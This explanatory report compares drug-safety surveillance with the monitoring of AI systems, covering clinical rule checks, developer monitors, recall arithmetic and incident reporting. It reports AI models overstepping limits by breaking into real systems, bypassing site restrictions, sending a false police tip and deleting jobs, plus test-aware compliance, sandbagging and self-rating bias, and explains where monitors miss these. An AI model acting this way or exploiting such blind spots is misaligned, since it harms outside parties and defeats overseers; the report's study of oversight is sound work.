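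FDA reviewers rejected a tool that would have ranked reports for them in a similar way. It predicted how likely each report was to describe a reaction that the medicine had caused, and the developers suggested that reviewers read the most likely ones first. Ball and colleagues explain that the ranking would have saved reviewers little work because they would still have had to assess every report. The reviewers also worried that the tool would misclassify an important report. The tool used some clues that the reviewers did not, and it ignored outside medical knowledge that they routinely applied.

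Their caution was reasonable, because ranking reports saves time only if people read the low-ranked ones less closely, and the tool was not accurate enough to justify that. By 2024 the agency was using machine learning for a narrower task, separating out reports that very likely contained too little information to judge a cause.

### Who is legally responsible

A company that uses AI keeps its safety duties, which do not pass to the software or its vendor. In the EU, the company that holds a medicine's marketing authorisation is responsible for monitoring that medicine's safety and must appoint a qualified person to oversee the work. In the United States, the company that holds a drug's approval must report adverse events to the FDA. CIOMS states that existing pharmacovigilance rules apply whether or not a company uses AI.

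The EU's AI Act adds strict duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight and records of the system's activity. CIOMS recommends assessing each pharmacovigilance tool separately, with legal advice where needed, and does not say that these tools are generally high-risk. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

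Ball and colleagues note that American companies generally don't have to submit the AI they use to process case reports to the FDA for approval. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 covers AI that produces evidence for regulatory decisions. It proposes judging a model's risk by how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.

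## Evidence on AI systems that monitor other AI systems

AI systems now produce more text and take more actions than people can read, so developers and researchers use other software, often a second language model, to check for problems. This monitor receives a record of what the first system did. The record may hold only final answers, or it may include actions, such as running a command or submitting a web form. Sometimes it also contains the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The monitor then scores the record, flags it, or blocks the output or action.

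Who acts on a monitor's findings varies, even within one company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs an offline monitor that reads records after the event and passes the worst cases to researchers. In its coding product, a classifier checks the actions an agent (a model that carries out long tasks by using tools) proposes before they run. If it denies an action, the agent can try something else, but after three denials in a row the user decides. Since August 2026, a classifier in Anthropic's test environments has also been able to block an action, end the task and alert a person.

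Most published recall figures come from constructed tests, in which researchers know what the monitor should find. Live use mainly yields counts of flags, because nobody knows how much misbehaviour occurred.

### Rule-based checks on clinical language models

Wu and colleagues tested clinical safety checks that use fixed rules instead of a second language model. With each answer, the supervised model must fill in a short form that gives the type of advice, its confidence, any missing information and the patient whose record it used. The software then applies 15 rules. One forbids giving a patient a diagnosis directly, and another requires a referral when the model reports low confidence.

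If an answer breaks a rule, the software usually sends the model instructions for fixing it and allows up to two retries. An answer that still fails goes to a clinician. If the model has used the wrong patient's identifier, the software blocks the answer at once, because acting on the wrong patient may be irreversible.

The team ran five models on 200 synthetic scenarios and 200 based on hospital records. It scored each model in two ways. With a handoff, a message telling the user to consult a healthcare provider replaced any answer the software had stopped. Without one, the original answer counted as delivered. The table gives the share of delivered answers that broke a rule in the synthetic scenarios, using the fullest version of the checks:

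| Model | No checks | Checks with handoff | Checks without handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The choice of model had little effect on what users received when there was a handoff, but a very large effect when there wasn't. A hospital that read only the middle column could badly misjudge the risk of running the same software at night with no clinician on call.

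Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to how well each model repairs its own answers. That explanation fits Qwen, which often produced an invalid form and repaired fewer than 10 per cent of its failed answers, and it fits Sonnet and Gemma, which repaired at least 75 per cent. But Llama 8B also repaired at least 75 per cent and still had a rate of 35 per cent. The software blocked about a third of Llama's answers outright, which implies that the model kept using the wrong patient's identifier. Models get no chance to repair that error.

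A larger test used 2,935 scenarios built from 645 patient encounters at three American hospitals. The checks cut the rate for Llama 70B, a bigger version of the same model, from 24.9 per cent to zero with a handoff and to 2.4 per cent without one. The software let 98 per cent of Llama 70B's answers through. Llama 8B also reached zero with a handoff, but only about 36 per cent of its answers got through, and its rate without a handoff was around 65 per cent.

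These rates measure compliance with the same rules that the software enforces, so they can overstate or understate danger. An invalid form counts as a violation even if the advice is sound. When the team gave Llama 8B extra training, its violation rate without checks rose by 13 to 38 percentage points, mainly because it stopped filling in the form properly. The rates can also miss harmful answers. An emergency physician found five among 30, all from the Llama 70B test, where the automated score was zero.

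The handoff scores also count a withheld answer as a safe outcome. The physician read 20 of the replacement messages and found none harmful, but all lacked critical information. No clinician took over any of these cases, so the test can't show how quickly a patient with an emergency would have got help.

Several rules rely on the model's self-reports, so they can miss a confident mistake, though the software also searches the answer's text for signs such as a specific dose. The team also tried a small statistical model to predict which answers were unsafe. Its AUC was 0.63, below the team's target of 0.70, and adding it did not help.

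### Monitoring medical AI after release

On 3 December 2026, the American patient safety non-profit ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 such devices. Under the plan Yesil describes, a group of American hospitals will supply 12 months of data from devices already in use, and ECRI will publish dashboards and evaluation reports. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so results will not be available for some time.

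The project is meant to catch drift, which is a change in a device's performance as patients, equipment or working habits change. It is also meant to catch faults in how a device fits into a hospital's other systems. The Epic sepsis model's alerts jumped when COVID-19 arrived, which shows why testing before release isn't enough. But measuring drift requires the right answer for each patient, which may not be known until months after a scan. A dashboard can quickly show that a device has started to flag more scans, but it will take longer to show whether the extra flags are correct.

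Voluntary reports are a weak substitute. If software that reads scans misses a small tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the cancer looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis when it is found a year later, and nobody has an obvious reason to report the software. In August 2026 ECRI opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors and appealed for more data on them. Yesil describes earlier tracking as fragmented reporting within hospitals.

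Marcus Schabacker of ECRI urged hospitals to decide, before buying a device, how they will detect failures and who can take it offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

FDA is also paying for research on using AI as the monitor. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes a contract to develop a "jury" of language models that judges AI-written radiology reports across a million examinations. As with a second human reader, a jury helps less if its members make the same mistakes, and a wrong verdict can look more certain when all the models agree on it than when it comes from just one.

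### What a developer's monitors catch

The most detailed figures from an AI developer are in an April 2026 risk update in which Anthropic evaluated its offline monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, then in use inside the company. The pipeline had two monitors, both based on another model, Claude Opus 4.6. One read only what the monitored model wrote, including its reasoning, and the other also read the prompts. The 72 per cent in the table is for the first monitor, and the other figures are for the second:

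| What the monitor read | Origin | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | Constructed | 100% |
| Hidden side tasks in a simulated workplace | Constructed | 94–97% |
| Single passages of reasoning from a model playing a misaligned role | Constructed | 72% |
| Transcripts that staff staged for an exercise | Constructed | 5 of 5 |
| Reckless or insecure behaviour in internal transcripts | Real | 5 of 7 |
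| All monitored internal traffic | Live use | 1% |

The monitor caught five of the seven real cases, one of the lowest recall figures, but seven transcripts are far too few to show that it does worse on real cases. The result is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 36 to 92 per cent. The sample may also overstate the monitor's recall, because somebody had to notice these transcripts before they could go into a test. An earlier version of the monitor, which did not reason in writing before giving its verdict, caught six of the seven but did worse than the newer version on most of the constructed tests.

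The 72 per cent figure came from a harder task, because the monitor saw one passage at a time. Anthropic found that the monitor sometimes missed passages in which the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. In a long transcript, the monitor usually has several chances to detect a problem, so recall should be higher for a whole task than for one passage.

Anthropic believes recall is high for most of the risks a coding agent poses, but says it could be very low against a model that knew the monitor's weaknesses. It also makes an exception for deliberate underperformance, which need not involve any forbidden action. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors mostly missed this in its GPT-6 Astra model.

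### From a flag to a human reader

Even a flag rate of one per cent produces far too many flags for people to read, so a second stage of software discards 95 per cent of them and summarises the rest. Researchers read around 50 transcripts a week.

Suppose a million exchanges include ten with serious misbehaviour, and the monitor catches nine of them. At a flag rate of 1 per cent, it raises about 10,000 flags, which the second stage reduces to 500. If the second stage keeps four-fifths of the real cases, about seven of the 500 are real, a precision of 1.4 per cent. The researchers would need ten weeks to read all 500, so how soon they find the real cases depends largely on how well the software chooses which flags they see first.

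The four-fifths figure comes from a very small test, in which Anthropic inserted the five staged transcripts into a day's traffic and the second stage passed on four. Anthropic did not run a similar test on flags from the other monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on recall. A change that halved the number of false alarms might, without anyone knowing, also have halved the number of real cases it caught.

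In live use, the pipeline alerted researchers to several of the most important dangerous actions and to some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. But it missed two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but the second did not pass them on, probably because its filters focused on more catastrophic risks.

People can also dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in separate reviews of the tasks used to train the company's models, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false positives. As a result, flawed tasks stayed in training longer.

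### What the monitors never read

A recall of 95 per cent applies only to what the monitor reads. In April, Anthropic's monitors covered most of the work its agents did through the company's most common tools, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. In that other traffic, a problem visible in a single exchange has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. If the problem appears in 100 exchanges, the monitor has about an 18 per cent chance of reading at least one. By the rule of three, it would have to appear in about 1,500 exchanges to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

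ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident that fell entirely outside the monitoring. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started others, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because the monitoring kept no record.

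A fault can also turn off a monitor that people believe is working. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors who rated Claude's answers. About 50,000 people took part, generating 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that one setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags. Reviewers would therefore have seen no flags from this traffic, whatever the contractors asked.

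Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts the company still had. According to ai.rud.is, the search flagged 62 transcripts, not counting deliberate tests, and the company found no worrying misuse among them. This is reassuring about the transcripts searched, to the extent that the search would have caught misuse in them.

### Replaying real incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more realistic kind of test. During cybersecurity exercises, several Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic ran the records of three of these incidents through monitors that had not been in use during the exercises:

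| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the coding product's classifier would have denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Actions the offline monitor flagged | About 1% | About 50% | Some, after the model described the harm |

The monitor flagged only 1 per cent of cases when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, but about 50 per cent when researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real, and the monitor treated its actions as permitted. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore make a monitor worse. It helped with the research model, where the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it.

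The clinical checks have a milder form of this weakness because they rely partly on a model's stated confidence. A monitor that reads the actions both with and without the reasoning would be less vulnerable, but it would need more computation and would probably raise more false alarms.

Two results were better, but both should be discounted somewhat. The classifiers that screen Claude's public versions for cyberattacks would have stopped all three incidents. But they triggered on the instructions, because the task was an attack exercise, so they would also have stopped every run that stayed within bounds. Anthropic leaves them off in such exercises for this reason. Anthropic also found in a replay that its new blocking classifier reliably caught the behaviour. It built that classifier in response to these incidents, so the replay shows that the classifier works on them but is weaker evidence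 that it would catch future ones.

### How long misbehaviour goes unnoticed

Anthropic found the first three break-ins in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and a fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August. Before then, the company had mostly used automated reviews to check a sample of its evaluation records after the evaluations had finished.

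The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Simple software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million (1.9 per cent), which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Those four incidents are the only direct check on the search's recall. Finding all four is compatible with a true recall as low as 47 per cent, and the company already knew what these incidents looked like.

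Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some of them belonging to American federal, state and local agencies. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It gave few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the sites. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

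In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (both October 2026). That delay includes the time Anthropic took to tell the police, so it doesn't measure the speed of its monitors alone. Faster offline monitoring would have let the police discard the tip sooner, but only a check that ran before Claude submitted the form could have stopped it.

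## Which lessons carry over and where the comparison fails

Two months would be a quick discovery in drug safety. For an AI model, whose developer can record every action, it was slow. Pharmacovigilance methods depend on conditions like these, and the conditions differ between medicines, people's work and AI systems:

| | Medicines | People's work | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of harm | Very low for most medicine-event pairs | Often 1% or more, as with dispensing errors | Sometimes a few in a million actions |
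| Records | Most reactions go unreported | Software logs orders and overrides, but seldom the real reasons | Developers can log nearly every action, but not its effects on people |
| Exposure | Often only roughly known | Usually known, such as the number of prescriptions | Known to the developer, rarely to outsiders |
| Time until the truth is known | Often years | Hours to months, if someone checks the records | Minutes for a deleted file, years for dependence on a chatbot |
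| Who can stop the harm | Doctors, companies and regulators, usually after some patients are hurt | A colleague, often before the patient takes the medicine | The developer, sometimes before the action runs |

### What the logs contain

The biggest advantage of monitoring AI systems over monitoring drugs is that developers who keep transcripts can search them again once they know what to look for, as Anthropic did after the break-ins. If doctors report 6 per cent of drug reactions, researchers can't easily recover the rest.

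A log records only what the AI system did, so it may show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice but not whether the user followed it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Many of these were presumably service faults rather than injuries, but the monitors still missed them.

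Outsiders have much worse records of incidents. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases contain only incidents that the press has covered or someone has voluntarily reported. They also lack figures on how much the systems are used, so a rise in recorded incidents could mean more harm, more use or more publicity.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate changes in reporting, use and harm for American chatbot users who sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Matching entries in one database rose sixfold, from two for 2024 to 12 for 2025. Using published figures on chatbot use, the team estimated that conversations in which users sought such help rose from 4 million to 12 million. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from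 2.4 million to 4 million. The estimated harmful share therefore fell from 60 to 33 per cent.

Separating exposure from harm is the right approach, but these numbers are weak. The harmful share comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models on conversations it described as challenging, and the team applied that share to every chatbot. The fall therefore just reflects OpenAI's results. The totals are also probably far too high, because most real conversations would be easier to handle than the test ones.

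### Ten real harms and 100,000 false alarms

Suppose a company's AI agents take 10 million actions a day and one in a million is harmful. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day. Even if it caught all 10 harmful actions, only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct. At three minutes a flag, reviewing them all would take 625 people working eight-hour days.

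A base rate this low is realistic for some kinds of misbehaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says monitoring found clear dishonesty in fewer than two in a million of the model's outputs. Attempts to get around restrictions were more common, but still below 100 in a million. The true rates could be higher, since the monitoring may have missed some cases.

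The same false-alarm rate would be tolerable in a pharmacy. If 1.5 per cent of 10,000 prescriptions contained a dispensing error, a monitor that caught all 150 errors would raise only about 99 false alarms.

Grouping actions into tasks doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. If each harmless action has a 1 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm, independent of the others, 63 per cent of harmless tasks with 100 actions will contain at least one. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain kinds of task, which would lower that figure.

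Drug safety teams handle the volume of reports partly by counting them before anyone reads them closely. An AI developer could similarly compare flag rates between model versions. A fault that affected one action in 1,000 would produce 10,000 extra flags a day, which would be obvious. Ten extra flags would go unnoticed because the daily total would vary by several hundred by chance. Counting can therefore find common faults but not a single disastrous action.

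The European Medicines Agency's list of designated medical events is a better model for those cases. A developer could list a few actions, such as switching off a log, that a person always reviews regardless of the monitor's score. This works only if those actions are rare in ordinary work.

### Models that notice they are being watched

A tablet has the same effect whether or not anyone is monitoring the patient. The people around it do react to monitoring, for example when doctors cancel an order after a warning and then enter it again. An AI system can itself react to being monitored. Upstox, an Indian brokerage that also publishes news, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 openly considered whether it was in training or being tested. When it suspected either, it generally complied more with safety expectations, an effect Anthropic called moderate. Anthropic did not think this was preventing the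 company from learning about important problems in the model.

That may be true of this model, but the behaviour undermines an assumption that drug safety researchers can usually make, which is that a medicine won't do less damage to a patient's liver just because the patient is in a trial. If a model misbehaves less in tests, the tests understate the base rate, and the cases they produce may be easier to catch than the ones in real use. Training can make this worse if a developer rewards a model for avoiding flags, because the model may learn to evade the monitor while still misbehaving.

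Monitoring can also prevent harm, since a model that always expects to be watched might always comply. But the developer would then need a way to learn how the model behaves when it doesn't expect to be watched.

### When two monitors miss the same harms

The obvious remedy for missed harms is a second monitor. Suppose each monitor misses a share p of harms, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. Counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, each monitor's result has a variance of p(1 − p), so the covariance between them is ρp(1 − p). The chance that both miss is the chance under independence plus this covariance:

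Joint miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two monitors each miss 20 per cent of harms and their errors are independent, 4 per cent of harms are missed by both. That share rises to 12 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20 per cent if their errors always coincide, in which case the second monitor catches nothing that the first misses.

When two monitors tend to miss the same harms, the share of harms that both miss rises by a larger factor if the monitors are good. Two monitors that each miss 1 per cent of harms would both miss one in 10,000 if their misses were independent, but about one in 200 if the correlation were 0.5. A safety claim that multiplied the two miss rates would then understate the risk by a factor of about 50.

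Researchers have measured this correlation among language models used as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. The last column shows what their results would mean for two monitors that each miss 20 per cent:

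| Judges | Error correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 7% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 13% |

These judges were assessing language and answer quality, not looking for harmful actions, so the correlation between real monitors could be higher or lower.

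Adding judges soon stops helping. A panel of n judges is equivalent to n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, which gives 2.2 for Kohli's nine and can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independence would predict fewer than one. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings, but that can't explain a gap this large. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent.

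Buying the second monitor from a different company does not reliably prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33 per cent by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

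A weaker monitor can be a better backup than a stronger one if its errors overlap less with the main monitor's. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were each wrong on about 8 per cent of questions, and two of them would both be wrong on about 4.8 per cent. The small open models were wrong on 34 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. One leading model and one small one would therefore both be wrong on about 3.6 per cent, though the small model would raise many more false alarms.

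The worst case is a monitor that shares blind spots with the model it watches. Suppose a model causes harm only when it fails to recognise a danger, which happens in 20 per cent of dangerous situations. The monitor also fails to recognise 20 per cent of them, and the correlation between the two systems' failures is 0.5. Both fail in 12 per cent of dangerous situations, so the monitor misses 12 of every 20 harms. Its recall is therefore 40 per cent, but a test on dangers chosen without regard to the model's mistakes would put it at 80 per cent.

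Drug safety has no equivalent of an AI monitor that resembles the system it checks, because a medicine doesn't make judgements. The closest human case is a reviewer with the same training and habits as the person whose work they check.

A model can also rate its own work too favorably. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as code changes. Models rated the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presented it as their own earlier output. GPT-5 separated its own working code from its faulty code almost perfectly when it rated the code in a fresh conversation (AUC 0.99), but less well when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply (AUC 0.89). Giving models more room to reason did not reliably reduce this bias.

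The bias was weaker or absent when the action came from another model, so a test on a fixed set of examples would often miss it. Having the monitor start a new conversation is an easy way to reduce the bias, but it does not remove blind spots that come from training.

### Algorithmovigilance

Peter Embí, a specialist in medical computing, proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for finding, understanding and preventing harm from algorithms in health care. Embí (2024) calls it "akin to pharmacovigilance". The Regenstrief Institute, an American health research centre, quotes Embí as saying that algorithms need continual monitoring because their performance changes with different data, settings and users. For example, alerts from the Epic sepsis model jumped during the pandemic.

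*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) describes how pharmacovigilance could be adapted to AI systems. Patients, clinicians and developers could report an "adverse AI-system reaction". Reports would use standard terms and record the software version. Each system would come with a leaflet listing known harms and how often they occur.

The proposed method for judging causes may work better for AI than the original does for medicines. An assessor can seldom restart a suspected medicine just to see whether the reaction returns, but a software team can rerun the same case as often as it likes, removing one component at a time to find the one responsible. The team must have kept the exact system version, inputs and settings, and it needs many runs if the output varies.

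*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing a monitoring plan before deployment, with alert thresholds, named people and criteria for withdrawing the system. This addresses the failure in the rofecoxib and benfluorex cases, where people saw the danger long before anyone acted. Thresholds agreed in advance are harder to dismiss than a new warning, though a company that sets its own could set them too high.

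### Reporting AI incidents

Outside health care, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called adverse event reporting a "critical first step" towards using evidence to judge regulation. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme to mental health harms linked to chatbots. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that regulators should run such reporting systems, because the company that deploys an AI system may itself need monitoring.

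The law already requires some incident reporting, but its scope is narrow. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires reports within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted California's definition of a reportable incident. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific reporting duties as of May 2026, and none of these laws requires the reports to be public.

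The false murder tip appears to fall outside all three laws. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent it on 18 July while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) adds that the model posed as someone who might know about the case. Nobody was injured. California's law does cover some events that cause no injury, mainly those in which a model deceives its developer, but Claude was not trying to deceive Anthropic.

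A case report about a medicine requires only a suspicion that it caused harm, and many reports describe minor harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses. Without one, regulators will mostly learn about a failure after it has seriously hurt someone. Wider reporting would bring more trivial reports, but drug agencies already sort through millions of those.

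### Objections to the comparison

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) objects that a medicine has a stable composition, while an AI system changes and depends heavily on its setting. Evidence about last month's version may not apply to this month's. Developers could treat each version as a separate product, but this would divide the evidence among the versions.

For harms that show up in a log immediately, small pieces may be enough. By the rule of three, 3 million actions without a harmful one make a rate of harm above one in a million unlikely, and the company in the example reaches that number in about seven hours. The objection is much stronger for harms that build up slowly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) lists dependence, the replacement of human company and the loss of skills. A model may be retired before its effects on users are clear, and those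 users will have used several other models in the meantime.

Deliberate misuse is even harder to monitor. Mengesha and colleagues' method could not classify trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Pharmacovigilance offers little guidance on this problem because it mostly deals with people who have no reason to hide a reaction.

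An AI developer can also change a system far faster than a drug company can change a medicine, and Anthropic's newest classifier can block an action before it runs. But a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The developer also profits from the system, so *The Watchtower Imperative* insists that evaluators be financially independent of the companies they assess. This is sensible, but independent evaluators would still need the developer's logs.

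### What four borrowed practices would require

An independent data source, such as insurance claims, could have helped to interpret the rofecoxib trials, because claims and trials are prone to different errors. For AI systems, a second source would have to record harm without relying on the same log as the first or on a similar model. User complaints and the records of websites that agents visit are good candidates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes between data on how companies build models into products, how people use the products, and what harm follows. Different organisations often hold these kinds of data and would have to share them, which is difficult because the logs contain personal details.

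Someone would also have to measure how often the monitors miss the same harms. With 50 known harms and two monitors that each miss 20 per cent, we would expect two joint misses if the monitors were independent and six if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. With 200 known harms, the expected numbers are 8 and 24, which are much easier to tell apart.

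Negative controls, in this case tasks known to be harmless, could show whether a monitor flags a new model more often only because the model writes differently. If flags on harmless tasks rose by half, a similar rise in live use would be no evidence of more harm. The tasks would have to resemble real work in length, tools and subject, and the model must not be able to recognise them as tests. Harmless tasks cannot show whether the monitor misses harms, so testing for that would require planted or known cases of harm.

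A dated test set would need incident records as they stood before anyone noticed the problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calls for richer timestamps, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's draft reporting form includes start, end and detection dates without formally defining them. The monitor must also not have learned about the incidents in training. Even then, the set would age quickly because last year's incidents may not resemble what this year's models do, whereas a list of reactions to a medicine stays useful for decades.

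A detection limit is the smallest rate of harm that a monitor would probably have detected. To state one, a developer must know how much activity the monitor read and its recall for harms like the real ones. The harm must also leave a trace in the log, and the model must not hide it. Suppose these conditions hold and the monitor reads the day's 10 million actions with 80 per cent recall. If reviewers check every flag and find no harm, a rate above about 1 in 2.7 million is unlikely. If they have time to check only 500 of the 100,000 flags, chosen at random, the limit rises to about 1 in 13,000, so 750 harmful actions a day could occur without reviewers finding any.
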